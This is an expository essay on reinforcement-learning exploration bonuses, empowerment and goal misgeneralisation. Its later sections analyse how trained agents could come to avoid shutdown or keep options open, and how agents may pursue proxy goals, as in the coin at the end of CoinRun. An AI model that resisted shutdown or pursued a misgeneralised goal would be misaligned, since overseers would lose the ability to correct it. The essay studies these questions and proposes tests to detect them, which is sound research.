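In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game scores only for evaluation. With features learned by Pathak and colleagues' method, the agents scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. With random features, they did so in 70 percent. An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that the game's emulator broke down.

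The researchers suggest that this works because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In some games, including Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random. A high score is therefore as much evidence about how the game rewards exploration as about what the agent learned to pursue.

Randomness is a more serious problem. Suppose the bonus is the surprise $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to what happened. A corridor earns the agent no bonus once the model has learned where it leads, but a television that switches to one of eight equally likely channels earns it 3 bits at every press, even if the model is perfect.

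Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the furthest room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently. The learned features didn't prevent the problem, probably because the agent could affect the screen by changing the channel, whereas it couldn't affect the leaves.

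Random network distillation removes this source of error because the target is a fixed function of an image the network has already received. But an agent could still earn a bonus by watching a screen that kept showing new images.

### Novelty within an episode

An episodic bonus starts afresh in each episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* compares two of them, E3B and NovelD. E3B pays

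$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t), \qquad C_t = \sum_{i \leq t} \phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where the matrix $C$ summarises the features of the episode's observations so far. If each observation has its own separate feature and $\lambda = 1$, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of visits in the episode. The first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.25 and the hundredth 0.01, and the next episode starts at 1 again.

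NovelD combines the episode with the whole of training. If $w(o)$ is the lifelong novelty of an observation, measured by random network distillation, the bonus is

$$b_t = \max\bigl(w(o_{t+1}) - \alpha\,w(o_t),\,0\bigr)$$

on the first visit to $o_{t+1}$ in the episode, and 0 on later visits. It pays for moving from familiar places into less familiar ones.

Another approach pays $-\log p(s)$, where $p$ is a running estimate of how often the agent is in each state. These are the variables that each bonus needs in the state:

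| Bonus | Extra variables |
|---|---|
| $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ | a visit count for every state |
| first visit only | a flag for every state |
| curiosity | weights of the prediction and feature networks |
| random network distillation | weights of the trained network, scaling estimate |
| E3B | the matrix $C$, weights of the feature network |
| NovelD | weights of the novelty network, observations seen this episode |
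| $-\log p(s)$ | parameters of the estimate, such as a mean and variance |

### Showing the agent its visit counts

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) adds such variables to the agent's input for count bonuses, E3B and $-\log p(s)$. The training program has to compute them anyway, but agents don't normally receive them. Without them, the reward for the same step can change over time with no corresponding change in the agent's input.

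In three mazes, agents that received the counts generally visited more of the maze than agents with the same bonus but no counts. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, agents without any bonus never reached it, and several algorithms came close to the best possible score only when they received the counts. One of these algorithms used a recurrent network, which could in principle have learned to keep counts without being given them.

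The results were less clear on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must move right at every step to reach a goal. On the largest grid, DQN with counts averaged 0.42, while the best version of a method that trains separate policies for exploring and for the task averaged 0.10. But on the second-largest grid, PPO, another learning algorithm, reached 0.07 with counts and 0.63 with separate policies.

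After training, Creus Castanyer and colleagues also edited the counts to mark every state in a maze as visited except one, and the agents headed efficiently for that state. The count map thus worked much like the goal given to a goal-conditioned agent.

### Exploring evenly in a single trial

So far only the rewards have depended on history. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, show that the best policy may have to depend on it too. Their objective is the entropy of the agent's visits,

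$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. Entropy is highest when the agent divides its time equally.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall between two rooms and has time for two room visits. If its policy depends only on its location, the best it can do is choose at random each time it is in the hall. Counting only the room visits, the possible results are:

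| Rooms visited | Probability | Entropy of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| left twice | 1/4 | 0 |
| right twice | 1/4 | 0 |
| one of each | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Over many trials, the robot spends half its visits in each room, so the entropy of its average behaviour is 1 bit, the maximum. But the average entropy of a single trial is only half a bit. A robot that remembers which room it has visited gets 1 bit every time. (Mutti and colleagues describe the three results in their version as equally likely, but two independent fair choices give the probabilities above.)

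Markovian policies are provably enough to maximise the entropy of average behaviour but not, in general, the expected entropy of one trial. Giving the policy a clock would be enough in the two-room example, because the robot could always go left first and right second, but it isn't enough in general if chance affects where the robot goes.

Finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard. A direct method treats every history as a state, and three states over nine steps allow $3^9 = 19{,}683$ sequences. But the final entropy depends only on the visit counts, and there are only 55 ways to divide nine visits among three states. A policy for this objective therefore needs only the visit counts and the current state, although the number of possible combinations of counts still grows quickly with the number of states.

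### Exploration without memory

An exploration bonus can lead an agent to information that it then fails to retain. The 2026 study of exploration and memory combined E3B, NovelD or no bonus with six kinds of network, one of which had no memory. In one task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, and every wrong step sends it back to the start. The path stays the same throughout the episode, so each mistake is informative to an agent that remembers it. Average success rates over ten runs included:

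| Network | No bonus | E3B |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 14% | 17% |
| GatedDeltaNet, a newer design | 17% | 63% |
| no memory | 6% | 0% |

In a second task, the agent had to look for a cue and remember it until reaching a junction. Three networks did no better than chance without a bonus and succeeded 91 to 98 percent of the time with E3B. In a third task, the agent saw a list of symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat it backwards. There was nothing to explore, and neither bonus made much difference.

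The invisible path is the reverse of the kitchen example. A reward machine with a single state can produce the reward, because the agent earns 1 whenever it reaches the visible goal. But the agent needs memory to earn it, as in the tiger problem.

Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step did not change the best policy, but without a bonus every network learned to stay where it was safe and never reached the goal. Either bonus restored the two best networks' success rates to between 55 and 59 percent. When the task reward was instead given for progress along the path, E3B hurt performance, and one network's success rate fell from 75 to 61 percent.

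### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what comes later. It is a channel capacity, a quantity from information theory that gives the most information a signal can carry. Here the agent's actions $A$ are the signal sent and the later state $S'$ is the signal received:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \bigl[H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\bigr].$$

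The first entropy measures how varied the later states are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once we know the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random, and $A$ can be one action or a sequence of actions.

If the actions determine the result, the second term is 0, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For a single action:

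| Robot's situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| can move to any of four cells | $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits |
| end of a corridor, can stay or step back | $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit |
| dead end with no way out | $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits |
| one of four cells at random, whatever it does | $2 - 2 = 0$ bits |

The last row also describes a television with four random channels. Watching it keeps producing reward for prediction errors but adds no empowerment, because the agent can't choose the channel.

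If the dynamics are fixed, empowerment is a function of the state, so a reward equal to it is Markovian without any extra variables. In large environments, a network has to estimate empowerment, and the estimate changes during training. The reward used then depends on the network's weights, as a reward based on prediction error does.

Empowerment also depends on whether $S'$ is a state or an observation. If it is an observation, an agent with a delusion box that can display any of 16 images has 4 bits of empowerment, even if it can't move. The convergence theorems use a different measure, formal power, which averages the value attainable under many reward functions. Turner and colleagues report that their measure gives intuitive results in some cases where empowerment doesn't.

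### Keeping options open as an end or as a means

An agent that maximises empowerment has a direct reason to keep its options open, even if it never uses them. It has 0 bits of empowerment when it is off, so it has a reason to avoid permanent shutdown whenever staying on would let it keep some control. This follows from the objective itself, without any assumption about what most goals favour.

Novelty bonuses can lead to similar behaviour because an agent usually has to keep moving to find new things. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that curious agents learned to avoid dying without any game reward or end-of-episode signal. Removing the signal was important because any steady positive reward would otherwise give an agent a reason to survive, as with Dreamer. Without the signal, rewards after death counted towards the agent's return, and death became an ordinary transition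 back to the start of the game.

Dying still reduced the agents' reward because it returned them to the start, which they had seen many times. Suppose unexplored areas give a reward of 0.1 per step and the start gives 0.01. If an agent takes 20 steps to get back to an unexplored area, it loses $20 \times 0.09 = 1.8$ in reward by dying, ignoring discounting. If the start were as unpredictable as everywhere else, it would lose nothing.

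A novelty bonus can even reward an agent for dying. In Burda and colleagues' tests of random network distillation, the bonus often rose sharply when the agent lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge. These experiments are evidence that novelty can give agents a reason to survive, but they don't test how an agent would treat an off switch, because death in a game isn't permanent.

A one-way door separates the two objectives. Suppose a robot can always choose among four cells of a hall, each of which it has visited 10,000 times. The door leads to a cupboard with one cell, which the robot has never entered and could never leave. Over the next 100 steps, without discounting, the totals are:

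| Objective | Stay in the hall | Enter the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, $\beta = 1$ | 1.0 | 18.6 |
| Empowerment | 200 bits | 0 bits |

The count bonus favours giving up every option for one new place. It would also favour switching off if the robot had never been off and the bonus treated the off state as a place like any other. If the robot earns nothing while off, the hall is better under both objectives, though only slightly under the count bonus. Novelty therefore gives the robot a strong reason to stay on only while there is plenty left to discover.

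### After the bonus is switched off

Designers usually add a bonus to help with training and don't need it afterwards. Removing it has no immediate effect on a policy whose weights are fixed, since the policy can act without receiving any reward. In the 2026 study, the bonus was never an input to the policy. The success rates on the invisible path therefore measure how well agents could find and remember the path without a bonus to guide them.

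Further training on the task reward alone could undo behaviour learned from the bonus, because neither E3B nor NovelD has the mathematical form that guarantees the same best policy with and without a bonus. The agents that learned Montezuma's Revenge from novelty alone suggest how this might happen. They scored best when they interacted with objects in the game, but the bonus faded as the interactions became repetitive, much as if someone had gradually switched it off. The agents then had no incentive to continue, and their scores didn't stay high. Burda and colleagues think that adding the game reward probably helped to preserve useful behaviour.

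Skills can also carry over to new places. Pathak and colleagues report that a policy trained by curiosity on the first level of Super Mario Bros. explored later levels faster than one trained from scratch. In a 3D game, an agent that had learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls did the same on a new map with different textures. The Mario transfer tests in the large-scale study kept the curiosity reward on, so they can't show whether an agent would keep exploring, or avoiding death, without it.

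The agents with edited count maps are more informative, because they sought out whichever state the researchers marked as unvisited. This suggests that training produced a general tendency to go to places marked as new, which could persist without the bonus as long as the agent still received a count map. It doesn't show whether the agents would avoid dead ends.

Researchers could test that with the hall and the cupboard. They could train some agents on novelty and others on empowerment, fix the weights, and offer each agent the one-way door, with the cupboard marked as familiar in some trials and new in others. Then they could train the agents further on a task reward alone and repeat the test. An agent that still avoided the cupboard, even when entering it earned more task reward, would have kept a preference for open options.

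## What do trained agents' goals range over?

An agent that kept avoiding the cupboard even though this lowered its task reward would favour something that its current reward function doesn't reward. Agents trained on an ordinary task reward can do this too. In several experiments since 2021, agents have earned high reward in training and then competently pursued something else in a new environment. Whether arguments about instrumental convergence apply to such agents depends on how training turns a reward into a goal, and on whether that goal ranks states, histories or actions.

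### What a reward does to a policy

Many agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. In its simplest form, the method changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return $G_t$ scales the step. Suppose a robot has a single weight $\theta$ and crosses to the kitchen with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50 percent at $\theta = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$, one crossing with a return of 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. A crossing with a return of 0 leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The calculation is the same whether the robot crossed to get to the kitchen, to earn a reward, or at random.

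Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* is about methods of this kind. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he doubts that training produces such agents by default. Suppose a robot that has learned to put trash in a can gets its reward when somebody presses a button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and the trash would stay on the floor.

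Turner argues that even though training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, it doesn't follow that those agents want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches the kitchen, and the kitchen is the only red room, then training also selects for reaching the kitchen and for reaching red rooms. Convergence theorems like the one for Q-learning don't show that the robot will want reward either, because they assume it has tried every action, and a robot that has never pressed the button hasn't.

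Reward is one candidate among many in these answers, and there are reasons to expect some agents to pursue it. If an agent trains on a wide range of tasks, reward may be the only thing the tasks have in common. An agent that already has a concept of reward when training begins may make some decisions because it expects reward, and training can then strengthen this tendency. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. Agents such as MuZero are designed to search for plans with high predicted reward, and a policy-gradient method could train a network that does something similar internally.

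An agent that pursued the reward signal itself could have a goal over states even if its training reward depended on history. Suppose a reward machine gives a robot reward for its second visit to the kitchen. A robot that wanted only the reward signal would favour any state in which the equipment delivers that signal, whether or not the robot had been to the kitchen.

### The coin at the end of the level

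Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

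After 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agents played well. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got through the levels, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ignored the coin much less often.

"Go to the end" could mean several things, so Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic. Across 950 images, it assigned much higher values to the end of a level than to other places, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

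The critic had therefore learned to value a place, while the actor had learned something closer to "move right". The actor's behavior could reflect a goal over states (be as far right as possible), a goal over actions (press right as often as possible), or a habit with no goal. Testing the agent on a floor that carried the player left whenever it pressed right, and vice versa, would help distinguish the first possibility from the other two.

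In another test, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In a third, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Keys had been useful in training only for opening chests, but the agents kept collecting them when they already had enough.

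Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how well a path fits two sets of explanations, one of goals and one of simple rules for reacting to whatever is in front of the agent. On a 20-by-20 grid, they constructed a path to where the target used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route, the probability was 0.07. Because each goal in the first set is a single square that the agent might want to reach, the test can distinguish a goal over states from a reflex but can't detect a goal over histories.

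### How rare the telling cases can be

Researchers have since measured how much variety in training is needed to prevent this. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins at varying positions in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could then find coins anywhere in it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety in training may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, and returns lie between 0 and 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in 0.5 percent of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return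 can therefore produce a mouse that always runs to the corner.

They tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of telling mazes from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 percent in two grid worlds and about 1 percent in the third. They also tried methods that keep choosing mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods choose such mazes more often. The strongest version worked at every share above zero, but it needed a separate program to calculate the best possible return. With estimated returns, the same method did worse than standard training in the grid world with keys and chests.

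The same arithmetic applies to goals that depend on histories. If a robot reaches the kitchen by an unusual route in only 0.5 percent of training episodes, it loses almost no reward by caring about the route. Choosing difficult episodes could correct this, but only if the training program can generate episodes with unusual routes.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents' behaviour in new environments is coherent enough to describe as a set of preferences. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one target throughout, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different target. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects,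 and recorded which object it reached first.

To test coherence, they gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73 percent of the time and the first over the third 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agent's choices to fit such scores, since each training maze contained only one object.

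Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem, so it is hard to state a general rule about which features an agent will pick up. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. If the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

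These preferences depend on the history of training, but that doesn't make them goals over histories, because each agent's scores are fixed once training ends. Each test episode involved a single choice, so the results can't show whether an agent that had just reached a cross would still prefer crosses.

### Goals that fit the training data

If many goals fit the same training, we can ask how many of them would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action was best in every state it visited during training. These reward functions assign a number to each state, so the set excludes goals over actions or histories.

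Their agent then enters a new state where one action is certain to shut it down. If it shuts down, the agent receives the reward for the off state once and nothing afterwards. If the agent stays on, it can reach other new states, some of which it can revisit indefinitely.

Suppose a robot in a new building can shut down or go to any of three rooms and stay there. The off state and the three rooms have rewards of 12, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 in some order. The robot receives the off state's reward once, but with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in a room forever is worth 10 times the room's reward. If the off state's reward is 12, the best room is worth only 10, so the robot shuts down. Swapping the 12 with any room's reward makes that room worth 120, so the robot stays on. Each goal that makes shutdown optimal therefore has three swapped versions that make staying on optimal, so the robot stays on under three-quarters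 of the goals in the orbit (the set of all orderings of the four rewards).

With $n$ such rooms, the share is at least $n/(n+1)$, and it can be higher. For example, if the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, shutting down is worth at most 4 and the best room at least 30, so staying on is better under every ordering.

The swaps involve only states that never occurred in training, so Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped goals fit the training data just as well as the originals. They list six simplifying assumptions:

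- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high enough that revisiting a state can be worth more than a single visit.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The argument also assumes that the agent's learned goal is a reward over states, and that the agent acts optimally for that goal in the new state. It needs a further condition if "best" means best among everything the agent could have done in training. Suppose the robot could have walked from its training building into the new one but never did. If a swap put a very large reward in the new building, staying out would have been a mistake, so the swapped goal would no longer fit the robot's behaviour in training.

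Some of these assumptions matter more than others. As in the Dreamer example, a negative reward for every step the agent stays switched on would favour shutting down. Such rewards are common in practice. For example, Brown and Young's agents received −0.1 for every step before they reached the target.

The hardest assumption to accept is that an agent's goal is chosen at random from the set of goals compatible with its training. In their CoinRun example, Krakovna and Kramar say that this set contains goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. By their definition, it also contains a goal that rewards standing at the start whenever the coin has been moved. Levels with moved coins never occurred in training, so any rewards for those levels fit the data. An agent with a goal drawn uniformly from this set could go anywhere in the new levels, but the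 real agents kept going right. Training evidently favours some compatible goals over others, and counting the goals doesn't account for this.

### The same argument for histories

Krakovna and Kramar's argument can be extended to goals over histories. The extension below is derived here and doesn't come from their paper.

Suppose a robot was trained in a building with a hall and a kitchen, in two-step episodes. It now works in the same building for three steps at a time, and the hall has a new off button. At the first step, the robot can press the button or stay in the hall. If it is still on, it can cross to the other room or stay where it is at each of the next two steps.

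If the goal ranks states, training has already constrained the values of the hall and the kitchen, and only the off state is new. There is no other new state to swap it with, so the $n/(n+1)$ result doesn't apply. The assumption that the robot can't return to familiar states is false here.

If the goal ranks complete histories, every three-step history is new, even though the rooms are familiar. Training has ranked only two-step histories, so we can swap the values of the longer ones without affecting the fit. The assumption about unfamiliar states, which is demanding for goals over states, holds almost automatically for goals over histories. The share of goals that favour staying on then depends on which histories we count, as in the earlier example with beeping:

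| What the goal ranks | New outcomes if on | New outcomes if off | Share that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0 | 1 | not determined |
| Observation histories | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Action-observation histories, with commands sent while off | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Action-observation histories, without such commands | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

The shares assume that each new history is equally likely to be the robot's favourite. This assumption is even less plausible for histories than it was for states. In longer episodes, a robot whose goal was drawn this way would be no more likely to go to the kitchen than it was before training. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, had fairly consistent preferences in mazes unlike any they had trained on.

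Suppose instead that training leads the robot to favour any history that ends in the kitchen, whatever its length. It then stays on, because pressing the button would stop it from ending up there. If training leads it to favour histories in which it never touches a button, it also stays on, but the reason is unrelated to keeping its options open. How training extends a goal to new histories matters more here than the number of new histories.

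### Three explanations of one walk

We often can't tell from training behaviour whether an agent has a goal over histories, or any goal. Suppose a hall, a corridor and a kitchen lie in a row from left to right. The robot always starts in the hall, and the training reward is 1 if it is in the kitchen after two steps. Compare two policies, "move right at every step" and "stay put". Training favours the first, and at least three different explanations fit a robot that has learned it:

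| What the robot learned | Starts in the hall (training) | Starts in the kitchen (test) |
|---|---|---|
| to favour being in the kitchen | right, right | stays |
| to favour seeing the corridor and then the kitchen | right, right | left, right |
| a habit of moving right | right, right | bumps into the wall twice |

The robot earns the full reward in training in all three cases, so more training of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. If the designer started some episodes in the kitchen but still based the reward on the room after two steps, the robots in the first two rows and the one that bumps into the wall would all still earn 1. To rule out the second and third explanations, the reward would also have to penalise unnecessary movement.

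### What could favour one kind of goal

Langosco and colleagues' agents had no recurrent memory and received one image at a time, which rules out some explanations of their behavior. An agent like this must respond the same way to any two histories that end in the same image. It can't go back to look at the corridor only when it hasn't seen it yet, unless the image shows where it has been. But a lack of memory doesn't imply a goal over states, because an agent without memory can still prefer moving right. Memory doesn't imply a goal over histories either, since the tiger agent needed to remember reports to maximize an ordinary reward on states.

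Trained agents probably don't have arbitrary goals over histories, because their capacity is limited. Four possible actions at each of ten steps give about a million action sequences, and a network is unlikely to store an unrelated value for each. The random twitching that Turner describes as optimal for a typical goal over action-observation histories is therefore a poor guide to how trained agents behave. But remembering whether the robot has been to the kitchen takes very little memory, so limited capacity doesn't rule out simple goals over histories.

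A preference for simplicity doesn't clearly favour goals that range over states either. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, the simpler feature was a direction. In the three-room example, the habit of moving right is probably the simplest of the three explanations, followed by the goal over states.

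Varied training environments can remove habits, because a fixed sequence of moves fails when the starting point or the walls change. But they distinguish two possible goals only if those goals require different behaviour in training. Moving the coin away from the end distinguishes "reach the coin" from "reach the end", but not from "reach the coin without ever turning back" if turning back is never useful. If the reward depends only on the state and the agent often has to reach the same state by different routes, it will lose reward by preferring one route. This is probably the strongest pressure towards goals that range over states, although it doesn't affect preferences about events that never happen in training.

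Planning could add to this pressure. An agent that predicts the states its actions will lead to and compares them can make the same comparison for sequences of actions it has never tried. Whether its goal ranks only those states depends on what its predictions include. For instance, MuZero's reward predictions can depend on past actions as well as images.

### Plans inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents direct evidence of planning in an agent with no explicit model of its environment. The agent is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

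The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes predicted far better from the network's activations than from the board itself. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate.

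To test whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added vectors from the probes to the network's activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. An attempt counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Where they changed the activations | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes the box the long way |
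|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 95% | 56% |
| Layer 2 | 90% | 73% |
| Layer 3 | 99% | 81% |
| Random vectors, any layer | 28–34% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that this agent isn't following a fixed habit, but weaker evidence about whether its goal ranges over final states or histories. The agent still got the boxes onto the targets after the researchers changed its route, which fits a goal over final states. But the probes recover what the agent is going to do, not how much it values the result, and the added vectors might have overwritten a preference for certain routes. The puzzle's reward also gave the agent no reason to learn a goal over histories. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and another type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

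In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to a language-model agent in grid mazes and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and its target. They combined probes with behavioural tests because behaviour alone can be misleading about an agent's goal. An agent that fails to reach a target may have the goal but lack the ability, and one that succeeds may reach it only as a means to another goal.

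An agent can have a map that includes the target without having a goal over states. A robot that favours seeing the corridor and then the kitchen needs to know where the kitchen is, and so does a robot that avoids the kitchen.

### Same state, different history

A more direct test would vary the history and the state separately. Suppose a robot with memory is in a corridor between a kitchen and an office and can see into both. We suspect that it either wants the kitchen to be clean or wants to visit every room once.

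In the first part of the test, the robot arrives in the corridor at the same step in every trial. In half of the trials it has come from the kitchen, and in the other half from a gallery. Its visits leave no trace, and the kitchen is equally dirty each time. In the second part, the robot always comes from the gallery, but the kitchen is dirty in only half of the trials. The three explanations predict different results:

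| What the robot learned | Same state, different history | Different state, same rooms visited |
|---|---|---|
| to favour a clean kitchen | same choice | choice changes |
| to favour visiting every room once | choice changes | same choice |
| a habit of turning left in the corridor | same choice | same choice |

The robot must be able to see everything relevant about the state. Otherwise its past could affect its choice by providing evidence, as the reports do in the tiger problem. It also needs enough practice with both routes so that neither confuses it by being unfamiliar. For an agent without memory, the first part is uninformative, because the agent can't respond to a difference it no longer has access to.

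Researchers could fit one set of Brown and Young's scores to all of an agent's choices, and then a separate set for each kind of history. If the separate sets predicted new choices no better than the single set, a ranking of states would be enough to describe the agent's behaviour in those trials. If the separate sets predicted better, the researchers could copy the network's memory from one trial into another, with the robot in the same place. If the robot's choice then followed the copied memory, that would confirm that its record of the past was responsible for the choice.

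The second part holds only the rooms visited fixed. The robot's observation history still differs depending on whether it sees a dirty kitchen or a clean one, so the test cannot distinguish a robot that favours clean kitchens from one that favours watching dirt disappear. Taping a photo over the lens would distinguish those two goals, and other pairs of goals would need their own tests. A finite set of trials cannot rule out a preference about an event that none of them includes, but the trials can include the events that matter most for instrumental convergence. For example, if the office contained an off switch, the same design would show whether the robot's willingness to press it depended on the state of the kitchen, on where the robot had been, or on neither.
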